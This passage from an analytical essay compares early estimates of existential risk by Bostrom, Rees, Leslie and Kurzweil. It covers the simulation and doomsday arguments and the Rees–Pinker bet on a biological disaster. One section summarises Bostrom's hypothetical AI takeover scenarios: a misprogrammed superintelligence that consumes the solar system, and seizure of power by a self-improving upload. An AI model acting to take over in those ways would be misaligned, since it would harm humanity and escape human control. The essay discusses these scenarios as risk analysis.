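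Bostrom also used what he called indirect methods, which rely on general features of the world instead of guesses about particular technologies. One starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations in a very large universe. Hanson had concluded that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible from far away must be extremely improbable, and he called this the Great Filter. Humans may already have been lucky enough to pass it, but if it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation at our stage may destroy itself.

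Suppose a billion suitable planets are close enough for us to notice a civilisation that spread through space from any of them, and we see none. The chance that such a planet produces one is then probably no more than about one in a billion. If only one planet in a billion gets as far as we have, we can infer nothing from this about the chance that a civilisation at our stage will go on to spread. But if one in a thousand does, that chance is probably no more than about one in a million.

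Bostrom thought the improbable step could well be in the past. His candidates included the first molecules that copied themselves, the first complex cells and sexual reproduction. The main evidence that these steps were difficult is that they took a very long time, though he admitted that this is not always a good guide. Oxygen breathing, for example, appeared late only because microbes needed hundreds of millions of years to fill the air with oxygen. He concluded that we could infer little about our chances from the Great Filter, so it hardly changed his estimate. Finding life that had evolved independently on another planet would change this by suggesting that the early steps were easy, and he thought that finding complex life would be especially bad news.

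He also gave little weight to humanity's past survival, because of the observation selection effect. Suppose that under one theory half of all Earth-like planets avoid disaster long enough for intelligent life to evolve, and under another only one in a thousand do. If the Earth were the only such planet, our existence would be 500 times as likely under the safer theory and would strongly support it. If there are a million such planets, intelligent beings are almost certain to evolve somewhere under either theory, and they will find themselves on a planet that avoided disaster. By this reasoning, our existence does not help us choose between the theories.

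This removes a reason for confidence but is not itself evidence of danger. It also matters mainly for natural hazards, because most of the man-made ones are new. Bostrom himself argued from past survival, saying that natural dangers seemed unlikely to kill us in the next century or two because humans had survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He warned that a selection effect might weaken this argument. If natural disasters often destroyed planets, we might expect to find ourselves at a more primitive stage of human history, but he thought nobody yet knew how to do that calculation. He therefore based his view that man-made dangers were the largest on considering the dangers directly.

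### Two arguments about observers

Bostrom did not apply the doomsday argument. He thought it might be sound in theory, but that our actual situation did not meet some of its conditions. He had already pointed to two difficulties: the possible existence of alien civilisations and the unsettled choice of reference class. His 25 percent therefore includes no increase from the argument, like Leslie's 5 percent and unlike Leslie's 30 percent, although Bostrom's estimate covers a wider range of outcomes and has no time limit.

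He did accept another argument about observers, and he called its conclusion pessimistic. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, first circulated in May 2001, supposed that a posthuman civilisation could run detailed simulations of its ancestors, and that the simulated people would be conscious. He estimated that one computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humanity in a second, using less than a millionth of its power. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then:

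f = (a × b × N) / (a × b × N + 1)

Here a is the fraction of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, b is the fraction of those that want to run such simulations, and N is the average number that each of them runs. If a and b are both one in ten and N is a million, f is 99.99 percent. With the same N, most people are unsimulated only if a × b is below one in a million. So either almost no civilisation becomes posthuman, or almost none of those that do want to simulate their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

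The effect on the risk depends on whether one accepts that one may be living in a simulation. Someone might start with a 20 percent chance that civilisations like ours fail, a 20 percent chance that they succeed but run no simulations, and a 60 percent chance that they succeed and run a great many. If she is certain that she is not simulated, she has to rule out the third outcome, and the chance of failure rises from 20 to 50 percent. If she accepts that she may be simulated, the chance of failure need not rise for this reason, but she has to add the risk that somebody shuts the simulation down.

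Bostrom concluded that it seems sensible to divide one's belief "roughly evenly" between the three possibilities. Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, likewise reads him as giving about a one-third chance that simulated people greatly outnumber the rest. An even division gives a one-third chance that almost no civilisation becomes posthuman, in which case humanity would almost certainly fail to become posthuman too. That failure could be extinction or a permanent collapse, both existential disasters, so this possibility alone would put the risk at about 33 percent, above Bostrom's lower bound.

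Bostrom did not make this connection himself, and an even division is weak support for a number. He justified the division by our ignorance, but someone who split one of the three possibilities into two could use the same reasoning to give each of the four a probability of one quarter. A one-third chance that nearly all civilisations fail must also be consistent with what we believe about actual dangers. Bostrom's argument shows that at least one of the three possibilities is true, which gives no reason to think them equally likely.

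### Biases in judging risk

Bostrom also suggested that a "good-story bias" might distort people's intuitions about risk. People see many films in which heroes defeat invading monsters or robots, and hardly any in which everyone suddenly dies, so exciting disasters may seem more realistic than dull ones. Correcting for this bias would shift probability towards the dull disasters and might increase the total estimated risk.

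The evidence from psychology did not clearly support a higher or a lower figure. In one survey, 94 percent of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and almost half expected to become one of the ten leading people in their field. People this optimistic about themselves might also be too optimistic about humanity. But other studies found that the public overestimates many ordinary dangers to health, and another suggested that people judge their risks fairly well. Bostrom also warned that errors about personal risks might not carry over to existential ones.

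### Artificial intelligence in Bostrom's lists

Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth of the eleven bangs. In his example, programmers mistakenly make a minor goal the machine's highest one. When someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Moravec had described robots that displace people by outcompeting them. Bostrom's machine could kill people without competition or hostility if it had a mistaken goal and enough power to pursue it. He assumed that much greater intelligence would provide the power.

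The example of a superintelligence killing every human does not fit Bostrom's definition of a bang very well. A bang is the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and the superintelligence would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. Humans would still be extinct, though, and Bostrom clearly meant to include this case.

Machine minds are even more prominent among the shrieks. The first is a takeover by an upload. Extra computing power could make an upload clever enough to improve itself, and each improved version would be better at making the next. If this happened suddenly, the uploaded person could become far more powerful than everyone else and prevent others from doing the same. The second shriek is a flawed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its mistaken goals. The third is a repressive world regime, which a small group could create if it controlled the first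 superintelligence and chose its goals.

The ranks limit how much of the risk could come from artificial intelligence. Bostrom ranked three bangs as at least as likely as a badly programmed superintelligence, so it can account for at most a quarter of the total probability of bangs. A flawed superintelligence is second among the shrieks, so it can account for at most half of the total probability of shrieks. The next table applies these limits to a total risk of 25 percent. Its divisions of the risk between classes are invented, because Bostrom did not give any.

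| Division of a 25 percent risk | Most that superintelligence with bad goals could contribute | The same, adding takeover by an upload |
|---|---|---|
| All bangs | 6.3 percent | 6.3 percent |
| Half bangs, half shrieks | 9.4 percent | 15.6 percent |
| All shrieks | 12.5 percent | 25 percent |

These are upper limits, so the true contributions could be close to zero. The table also leaves out regimes that use a superintelligence and whimpers in which machine minds evolve. Bostrom explained that such minds could evolve very fast because they could copy and alter themselves almost instantly. Those that spent resources on play or other unproductive "hobbies" would lose to those that did not, and the winners might not be conscious. He thought the only protection might be a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

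Bostrom dismissed only one form of machine danger, a conventional war between humans and robots of about human ability. He called its probability "extremely small", although he noted that the idea was common in the mass media.

Despite these dangers, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early. He argued that it could advise on policy and speed up the development of defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also saw no benefit in delay, because the dangers of superintelligence were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what".

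This argument assumes that the risk from superintelligence does not depend on when it arrives. Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10 percent risk when nanotechnology comes first. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the risk from nanotechnology to 2 percent, the chance rises to about 88 percent. But if hurrying to build superintelligence first makes people more careless and doubles its risk to 20 percent, the chance falls to about 78 percent. With these invented figures, hurrying lowers the chance of survival whenever it raises the risk from superintelligence above about 17 percent.

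Bostrom allowed one main exception. If it were important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds rather than by programming an artificial one, early nanotechnology could help by making uploading much easier. But he also ranked takeover by an upload first among the shrieks.

### Why 25 percent?

Bostrom gave two general reasons for a substantial figure. People were doing things nobody had done before, and he saw no reason to think we would survive the products of advanced civilisation. The second reason puts the burden of proof on the optimist, but, as with Leslie's physics disasters, being unable to rule out a disaster is no more reason to choose 25 percent than 5 percent.

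The breadth of the event does more to support a high number. Bostrom's four lists contain 23 entries, counting the four for unforeseen dangers. If they are mutually exclusive, the total depends on their average probability in this way:

| Average probability of each entry | Total |
|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 5 percent |
| 1.1 percent | 25 percent |
| 2.2 percent | 50 percent |

Someone could therefore reach 25 percent while thinking each danger very unlikely. But for most of these entries, nobody in 2002 had evidence that could distinguish a 0.2 percent risk from a 1.1 percent risk. Long lists can also inflate a total, because the probabilities people give to the parts of a question often add up to more than the probability they give to the whole.

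Bostrom wrote that the indirect arguments added important constraints, but that he had no room for the details. Beard and colleagues classed his figure as an individual judgement, a method they rated low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. It seemed to them that he had started with a probability from indirect arguments and then adjusted it. This seems to overstate the role of those arguments, because he learned little from the Great Filter and declined to use the doomsday argument. Only the simulation argument clearly made him more pessimistic. Most of the 25 percent probably came from his own view of the technological dangers.

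Bostrom's 2002 paper gives no reason to reject a probability of 50 percent, which his lower bound of 25 percent allows. His case against 5 percent rested mainly on his opinion that so low a figure would be misguided. He replied in advance to readers who preferred a much lower figure, writing that even at about 1 percent the subject would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake. He repeated the point in his 2006 article for probabilities of 5 and 1 percent.

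The reply is strong because, with 6 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to 60 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. That is enough to justify research into the subject, which Bostrom complained had received less scholarly attention than the dung fly.

Some of his other proposals are justified only by a much higher probability. He argued that states might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate advanced nanotechnology, even if it had attacked nobody. He defended this only if failing to act would "with high probability lead to existential catastrophe". A 1 percent risk would not meet that condition, and neither would a 25 percent risk from all dangers together, because a government deciding whether to attack would need to know the risk from that country's nanotechnology.

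## Rees's even odds for civilisation, 2003

A year after Bostrom published his lower bound in a specialist journal, Martin Rees gave his odds in a book for the general public. Rees, a cosmologist at Cambridge, had lectured for years on arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists, and he built the book from his notes. It came out in the United States in March 2003 as *Our Final Hour* and in Britain on 1 May as *Our Final Century*. Rees had ended the British title with a question mark, but his publisher deleted it, he recalled in a lecture printed in the New Statesman (2014).

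Early in the book, Rees put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilization on Earth" would last until 2100. The physicist Robert Park quoted the passage at length in *End of the world?*, his 2003 review for Issues in Science and Technology.

### What would count as failure

Just after giving the odds, Rees wrote that human choices could secure the future of life on Earth and perhaps far beyond it, or that technology could "jeopardize life's potential, foreclosing its human and posthuman future". The second outcome, a much larger loss than the end of civilisation, is close to Bostrom's existential disaster, but Rees said only that it could happen. His fifty-fifty odds were for the survival of civilisation, although a trade listing for the American edition replaced "our present civilization" with "our species".

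In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, Rees said he was not predicting the end of the world. He thought there was a 50 percent chance that civilisation would "suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war", but that it was unlikely everyone would be wiped out. In the lecture that the New Statesman printed, he again said that he hadn't thought "we'd wipe ourselves out". His estimate therefore did not refer to extinction, for which he gave no number.

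The book's figure is a lower bound on the risk, while the interview's "a 50 percent chance" is a best guess. The interview also refers to a setback, which is milder than the book's failure to survive, because a civilisation can suffer a terrible war and recover.

Rees described a third kind of failure in a newspaper article, *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), which Times Higher Education published shortly before the book. Small groups might cause one outrage after another, and people would know that nobody could prevent the next. The fear and economic damage might become so widespread that "society corrodes and regresses", even if no single event came close to the scale of a nuclear war.

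Rees did not say how many deaths, or how long a breakdown, would count as the end of present civilisation, so two people could agree about everything that happened before 2100 and still disagree about whether civilisation had survived.

### Power in the hands of individuals

Rees's main argument was that more people would become able to cause a catastrophe. In the twentieth century, only the few people who controlled the superpowers' nuclear weapons could have destroyed civilisation, but Rees expected biotechnology and computer networks to give ordinary citizens enormous destructive power. He did not think people would become more malicious. He told Vision that only a small fraction of people had ever wanted mass destruction, but that a single such person might in future be able to cause it.

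The argument is easier to see with some mathematics. Suppose that n people are each able to cause a disaster, and that each has a probability q of doing so in a given year, deliberately or by mistake. If they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The following table uses an invented value for q of one in 10 million.

| People able to cause a disaster | Chance in one year | Chance in 100 years |
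|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a million | 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 percent |
| 100,000 | 1 percent | 63 percent |
| 1 million | 9.5 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

A disaster can go from very unlikely to almost certain simply because more people have the means to cause it. The calculation supports Rees's concern about how many people have those means, but nobody knows q, and defences such as vaccines and surveillance could reduce q as n grows.

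Rees himself saw a limit to the argument. If millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine, one irrational act or mistake could kill everybody. He thought such a situation might be too unstable ever to arise, like a very tall house of cards. But he expected that well before that point, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of his time.

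He also thought modern societies would spread the damage. Park gave the example of a fairly small fault in Ohio that cut off electricity across the north-eastern United States and parts of Canada in August 2003. Rees added that news coverage could make a local catastrophe affect the mood of the whole world. He doubted regulation would help much, because governments would find it very hard to enforce rules worldwide.

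Nuclear weapons were still part of his case. He thought the end of the Cold War had reduced the risk of a war fought with tens of thousands of warheads, but had left a greater risk that a regional conflict would involve a few. The reduction might be temporary, because he did not expect the United States to remain the only superpower for more than a few decades. A new standoff within the century could be as dangerous as the old one.

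According to Bible Study Tools' *Fear, Apocalypse*, a June 2003 Reuters story reported that Rees put the risk of an apocalyptic disaster at 50 percent, up from 20 percent a hundred years earlier. If these figures are for the twenty-first and twentieth centuries respectively, and the yearly risk is constant within each century, it roughly tripled, from 0.22 to 0.69 percent. The 20 percent figure makes sense only as a hindsight estimate that includes the Cold War, since nobody in 1903 had a weapon that could destroy civilisation.

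### Likely disasters and total ones

Rees discussed dangers of very different sizes and likelihoods.

| Danger | Worst outcome | How likely Rees thought it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack or accident | Engineered viruses wipe out whole populations | He expected one to kill a million people by 2020 |
| Nuclear war | A catastrophic setback for civilisation | All-out war less likely than in the Cold War, but possible again within the century |
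| Self-copying nanomachines | Everyone dies | Remote |
| Accident in a particle accelerator | The Earth is destroyed | A billion to one against, or lower |

Biological disasters and nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people, but Rees thought extinction was unlikely, which implies that he expected some people to survive them. The nanomachines and the accelerator could kill everyone, but he thought either disaster very improbable. Most of his 50 percent must therefore come from disasters that some people would survive.

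He nevertheless gave the improbable dangers a chapter, which he called a "Pascalian wager" after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The idea is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. An accelerator accident with a probability of one in a billion, in a world of 6.3 billion people, has an expected loss of about six lives. The expected loss becomes large only if one also counts the people and other beings who might have lived later, as Rees did when he wrote about the future of life in the cosmos.

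His example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some physicists had feared that the collider might start a process that destroyed the Earth or even the universe. Rees accepted that such scenarios "may be extremely unlikely". He asked who should decide whether to run an experiment that has scientific value but also a tiny chance of killing everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk.

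Park considered this the most important question in the book, but warned that too much caution can do harm. If HIV had appeared ten years earlier, he wrote, doctors could not have identified the infection before patients developed AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse. He also put the risk from self-copying nanomachines at zero, because they would run out of food as bacteria do. Even if Park was right about nanomachines, Rees's odds would hardly change, since Rees already considered that danger remote.

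Rees also included environmental damage among the threats. The American subtitle names "environmental disaster" alongside terror and error, and the contents page of *Our Final Hour* lists a chapter on human threats to the Earth. In his newspaper article he wrote that carbon dioxide in the air had begun to rise unusually fast within about 50 years, after falling slowly for most of the planet's history. But he gave no probability that this would bring down civilisation. The diplomat and environmentalist Crispin Tickell reviewed the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003). He thought population growth, pollution, climate change and the loss of species were all getting worse but did not threaten the survival of civilisation.

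### Superintelligent computers

Rees mentioned superintelligence in the opening chapter, at the end of a list of new hazards quoted in *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*. He first listed engineered viruses that could wipe out populations and techniques that could change human character. He then added that "we may even one day be threatened" by nanomachines that multiply out of control or by superintelligent computers. He gave no specific date in that sentence, whereas Joy had named 2030 for intelligent robots.

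Rees used nearly the same sentence in his newspaper article, but ended it after the changes to human character, leaving out nanomachines and computers. He may only have been saving space, but he kept the viruses, and the rest of the article is about individuals who misuse biology or computer networks. He did write hopefully there about "exotic machines" that might help to spread life from Earth through the galaxy.

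Rees's dates for new technology concern changes to people. He thought drugs and implanted chips might have altered human minds and personalities by the middle of the century. He told Vision that electronic implants were still science fiction but might not be in 50 years. In the same interview, he gave information technology as a reason for optimism, calling it "benign" because it could improve people's lives without using more raw materials.

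Artificial intelligence probably contributed little to Rees's fifty-fifty odds. No chapter title refers to it, and *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* (2003), Jon Turney's review for the Independent, said that biological error and terror alarmed Rees most. But Rees knew the debate about intelligent machines. Fourmilab's hostile review complained that he called Kurzweil a "guru" but introduced Joy more respectfully, as a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Park counted superintelligent computers among the book's main subjects, along with engineered germs and nanomachines.

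Rees also differed from Leslie about what would be lost if machines or altered humans replaced us. Leslie counted replacement by computers as extinction. Rees regarded a "posthuman future" as one of the things a disaster this century could prevent, so he might not have counted a gradual change into something else as a failure.

### A chapter on the doomsday argument

Rees explained the doomsday argument in his tenth chapter, "The doomsday philosophers". He compared a pessimistic future, in which only 100 billion people will ever live, with an optimistic one, in which humanity lasts for many thousands of years and trillions of people are still to come. *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles* (2004), a blogger's critique, reproduces much of his explanation.

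He allowed that, in his pessimistic future, humans might survive for longer than a century or two with a "much diminished population", since this would also keep the total small. A permanent collapse of civilisation could therefore fit the argument as well as extinction does.

Rees was uneasy about the reasoning, which reminded him of George Orwell's remark that only a real intellectual could believe something so foolish. But he admitted that "pinpointing an explicit flaw is not a trivial exercise", and thought it worth looking for one because nobody welcomes a new reason to expect the end of humanity.

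Rees does not seem to have used the argument to set his odds. If the optimistic total is 10 trillion people, the Bayes factor is 100, which would raise a 5 percent chance of the pessimistic future to 84 percent. Someone who accepted that result would expect humanity to die out or dwindle permanently. But Rees told Vision he was "very open-minded" about whether the next hundred years would bring improvement or catastrophe.

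The blogger called the book as a whole sane and well argued, but thought this argument much less plausible than the rest. One of the objections applies the same principle to animals. If we should assume that a species is not at a special time in its history, then we should assume that tigers and pandas are not near the end of theirs, although both are plainly in danger.

### Guesswork and optimism

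Turney called the fifty-fifty figure "pretty much guesswork" because, he wrote, most of the dangers were "zero-infinity" risks, with a very small chance of something extremely bad. His point supports a stronger criticism than the one he made, because a few very small risks cannot add up to 50 percent. A thousand dangers with odds of a billion to one against would together carry a risk of only one in a million. The figure therefore depends on the dangers that Rees thought fairly likely, above all biological ones.

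Tickell wondered whether Rees was right and said he had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people recognised the problems. He noted that many earlier predictions of apocalypse had failed, but also that about 30 urban societies had developed in the past 10,000 years and only ours remained.

Those societies provide a historical record of collapse, which doesn't exist for extinction. But the record does not obviously support even odds. If the yearly risk is constant, a 50 percent chance of failure by 2100 implies that a civilisation lasts about 140 years on average. Ancient Egypt and Rome both lasted far longer. Rees would have to show that modern technology has made our civilisation much more fragile than theirs, which he attempts with his argument about individuals. However, none of those societies covered the whole world, so one could fall without affecting others.

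When critics called his scenarios wildly far-fetched, Rees answered, "I think that some of them indeed are", and gave the accelerator accident as an example, according to the South China Morning Post's *doomsday prophet places bet against odds*. But he defended his overall odds. He told Vision that only an optimist could think a disaster as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war unlikely, and that people who called him ultra-pessimistic were in denial about the growing power of individuals and small groups. His argument explains why he thought the risk was rising, but not why he put it at 50 percent instead of 20.

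### The wager on biological disaster

In 2002 Rees also made a prediction that people could check within his lifetime, through Long Bets, a project that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly had founded to improve forecasting. As Wired explained, someone makes a public prediction, any sceptic can bet money against it, and the organisation tracks the wager. Rees staked $1,000 that by 2020 "an instance of bioerror or bioterror will have killed a million people". By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. He said he hoped to lose, but Turney and the South China Morning Post reported that he expected to win, so he must have thought the chance was above 50 percent.

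Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had written two books about the historical decline of violence, poverty and disease, accepted the bet in 2017. They described it in a joint New Statesman article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker: Wagering on catastrophe* (2021). The stake was now $400, with the winnings going to charity. Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The deaths or injuries had to fall within a six-month period beginning no later than 31 December 2020. "Casualties" normally includes the injured and the sick, so this version was easier to satisfy than the one in the book. The terms excluded natural pandemics.

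Pinker argued that people treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, which distorts the odds. He also thought that a very specific kind of disaster that had never happened was unlikely to happen by the deadline. Few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to make a superbug. In the formula above, this is a reason to think q is very small. It is a good argument against expecting terrorism but a weaker one against expecting accidents, because the people who might let a dangerous virus escape by mistake are skilled researchers who don't want to harm anyone.

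Such research became more common after Rees made his prediction. In 2011 two groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, showed that it was surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus both more deadly and more transmissible. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised horsepox, an extinct virus, which implied that someone could also synthesise smallpox.

Covid-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, writing about the wager in the Spectator in December 2024, the virus had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by that December. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) said it was "already clear" that Rees had won. But the death toll could not settle the bet, because Rees would win only if the virus had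 come from a laboratory.

When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed at once to wait for better evidence, because they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2022 they adopted a rule that, as Ridley (2024) described it, would make Rees the winner if two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

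Ridley, who favoured the leak, wrote in the last month that none of the eleven agencies had endorsed it and that Pinker would almost certainly win. The list included the Chinese agency, which Ridley thought would never blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England, which no longer existed. By then Rees and Pinker both leaned towards the leak. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin of the virus", and Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6 but still expected to win. The rule therefore tested whether public agencies would commit themselves to an opinion, and a win for Pinker would be very little evidence that the virus was natural.

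If the origin of the virus became known, the result of the bet would be evidence about biological risk, and a win for Rees would be stronger evidence than a loss. Suppose one person had given the event a 60 percent chance and another had given it 5 percent. If a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, the evidence would favour the first person's estimate by a factor of 12. If the pandemic was natural and no other event met the terms, the evidence would favour the second person's estimate by a factor of only about 2.4, because the first person had also allowed a 40 percent chance that the event would not happen.

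Neither result would be much evidence about whether civilisation will fall. A million deaths would be about one in 7,800 of the people alive in 2020, and civilisation survived a pandemic that killed more than that. Rees gave even odds to a collapse, which would require far worse events or a long series of attacks and accidents that people could not stop.

Civilisation's survival to the bet's deadline at the end of 2020 is also weak evidence against his odds. If the yearly risk were constant from 2003 to 2100, a total risk of 50 percent would imply an 88 percent chance of surviving the first 18 years, and a total risk of 5 percent would imply a 99 percent chance. Surviving those years therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1. Rees expected individuals to become more powerful as the century went on, which would put most of the danger later and make the evidence weaker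 still.

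## The figures on one scale, and how later writers changed them

Rees's 50 percent is the highest of the early figures, but it concerns a different event from Leslie's or Bostrom's. Kurzweil's odds, which Joy printed beside Leslie's, concern yet another. The table gives the terms of each estimate, with Kurzweil's odds of survival converted to odds of failure.

| Author and year | Risk | Event | Horizon | Bound or best guess | Doomsday argument | Place of artificial intelligence |
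|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996, starting figure | 5 percent | Human extinction, including replacement by machines | 500 years | Best guess | Not yet applied | One of three dangers from computers |
| Leslie, 1996, article | 40 percent | The same | 500 years | Best guess | Applied at a discount | The same |
| Leslie, 1996, book | 30 percent | The same | 500 years | Low end of his range | Applied at a discount | Part of one entry, "computers", in a long list |
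| Kurzweil, 1999 | Below 50 percent | A species destroys itself before it merges with its computers | About a century | Upper bound | Not used | Both a danger and the means of survival |
| Bostrom, 2002 | At least 25 percent | Existential disaster | None given | Lower bound | Rejected | Fourth of eleven "bangs", and prominent among the "shrieks" |
| Rees, 2003 | At least 50 percent | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | Lower bound | Discussed, apparently not used | Last in a list of new hazards |

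Leslie's tone changed along with his estimate. In his newspaper article, he put humanity's chance of lasting another five centuries at "little more than a half". Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates while working with the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Leslie as calling the chance "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent" in his book. The two figures are only ten points apart, so an author's wording is a poor guide to the size of an estimate.

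### The chance per century

If the yearly risk is constant, each figure can be converted to a risk per century. Converting Bostrom's 25 percent also requires guessing the time horizon, so the next table shows the results for three possible horizons.

| Estimate | Horizon | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie's 5 percent | 500 years | 1.0 percent |
| Leslie's 30 percent | 500 years | 6.9 percent |
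| Leslie's 40 percent | 500 years | 9.7 percent |
| Bostrom's 25 percent | 500 years, if he meant that | 5.6 percent |
| Bostrom's 25 percent | 200 years, if he meant that | 13.4 percent |
| Bostrom's 25 percent | 100 years, if he meant that | 25 percent |
| Rees's 50 percent | 97 years | 51 percent |

Bostrom's figure is more than three times Leslie's 6.9 percent if it covers one century, equal to Leslie's if it covers about 400 years, and slightly lower if it covers five centuries. Rees's figure barely changes, because his horizon was already close to a century, but it is still the chance that civilisation will fail rather than that humans will go extinct.

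Aird made the same conversions for Leslie and Rees but left Bostrom's figure unconverted. An archived version of Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* puts Leslie's risk at "around 9% per century", which is too high. Simply dividing Leslie's 30 percent by five centuries gives 6 percent per century, and a constant risk of 9 percent per century would add up to about 38 percent over five centuries.

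### When the danger comes early

These conversions spread the risk evenly over time, but Leslie thought the next century and a half would be far more dangerous than the period after it. The following table shows how much the timing matters when the total risk stays at 30 percent over five centuries.

| Timing of the danger | Risk in the first century |
|---|---|
| None until the third century | 0 |
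| The same every year | 6.9 percent |
| Highest in the first century, then halving every century | 16.8 percent |
| All within the first 150 years, at a constant rate | 21.2 percent |
| All within the first century | 30 percent |

The fourth row is an extreme version of Leslie's description. It would make his risk for the first century three times the converted figure, and not far below Bostrom's 25 percent if Bostrom's figure also covers a century. The assumption of a constant hazard could therefore explain most of the apparent gap between the two men.

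The same assumption distorts Rees's figure when someone extends it to a longer period. Fifty percent over 97 years becomes about 97 percent over the five centuries that Leslie considered. Rees made no such forecast. *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, a notice from CSER, the Cambridge research centre he co-founded, cites a newspaper interview from when his later book *On the Future* came out. The interviewer reported his view that this was probably "the pivotal century in human history". If this century is exceptionally dangerous, its risk is a poor guide to the risk in later ones.

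### What the wider figures imply about extinction

Even when converted to the same period, the figures still refer to different events. Extinction would end present civilisation, so it can't be more likely than the end of civilisation over the same period. If Rees's 50 percent were a best guess, extinction by 2100 could be at most 50 percent likely. But his figure is a lower bound on the risk to civilisation, so strictly it doesn't rule out any probability of extinction, however low or high. The same applies to Bostrom's 25 percent.

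If the risk to civilisation is exactly 51 percent per century, about one in seven such failures would have to end in extinction to match Leslie's 6.9 percent, or one in fifty to match his 1.0 percent. Rees thought it unlikely that everyone would die, which is compatible with either fraction, so he and Leslie may not have disagreed about extinction.

### The weight of artificial intelligence

None of these authors gave a separate probability for artificial intelligence, so readers can compare only where each man placed it in his lists and how much he emphasised it.

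Bostrom's ranking puts a badly programmed superintelligence at no more than a quarter of the risk from bangs, but it sets no minimum above zero. Leslie's remark that computers were the main threat in the near future would be only slightly more informative, even if he meant that they were the largest danger over all five centuries. The largest of 20 mutually exclusive dangers must account for at least a twentieth of the total, so computers would contribute between 0.25 and 5 percentage points of his starting 5 percent. That range also includes the risk of computers starting a nuclear war by mistake, which has nothing to do with machine intelligence.

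Emphasis is even harder to interpret, because authors often write at length about dangers that need explaining, whether or not they think them likely. Leslie's article has one sentence on computers' control of nuclear weapons, one on the failure of information systems and four on machines that might overtake and replace humans. This suggests that replacement interested him most, but he gave about twice as much space to the physics disasters, which he introduced as "more exotic dangers".

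The order in which an author lists dangers is also an unreliable guide to how likely he thinks they are, unless he says it is a ranking. In his 2006 article, Bostrom discussed engineered diseases, particle accelerators, nuclear war and nanotechnology before computers more intelligent than humans, although in 2002 he had ranked superintelligence above both engineered disease and physics disasters. Rees mentioned superintelligent computers last, which is weak evidence that he thought them the least likely hazard on his list, and his cautious wording, that they "may even one day" threaten us, is better evidence.

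Some comparisons are still reasonable. Leslie, Bostrom and Rees all counted machines among the possible causes of disaster. Bostrom gave superintelligence a definite and fairly high rank, and he described more ways for it to ruin the future than the other two. Rees gave it the least attention. By the early 2000s each had named something other than machines as the greatest danger: Leslie chose germ warfare, Bostrom the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and Rees biological terror and error.

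But Bostrom's probability for a disaster caused by machines was not necessarily higher than Rees's. If Rees had attributed 2 percent of his 50 percent to superintelligent computers, and Bostrom 4 percent of his 25 percent, both would have put the risk from machines at 1 percent, despite the difference in emphasis. These shares are invented, but they are consistent with the published figures.

The doomsday argument complicates the comparison further, because it might not raise every danger equally. Suppose that one percentage point of Leslie's initial 5 percent came from replacement by machines and the other four from disasters that leave no successors. The increase from 5 percent to his 30 percent implies a Bayes factor of about 8.1.

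| Treatment of machine successors | Replacement by machines | Other causes of extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not count as observers | 6.0 percent | 24.0 percent | 30.0 percent |
| They count, and there are as many of them as there would have been humans | 0.8 percent | 25.3 percent | 26.1 percent |

In the second row, a future full of machines has as many observers as a long human future, so the argument gives no reason to favour it over human survival. The probability of the machine future falls slightly because the argument makes the other causes of extinction more likely. Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, so the first row fits his view better. A reader who expects conscious machines, and counts them as observers, should give artificial intelligence a much smaller share of Leslie's final figure, though not necessarily of his 5 percent.

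### How independent the figures were

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom surveyed "three serious books and one major paper" and called it "unsettling" that people who had studied the subject seemed to agree that the risk was serious. The books were by Leslie, Rees and the American judge Richard Posner, who gave no number, and the paper was Bostrom's own. Such agreement is strong evidence only if the writers reached their conclusions independently.

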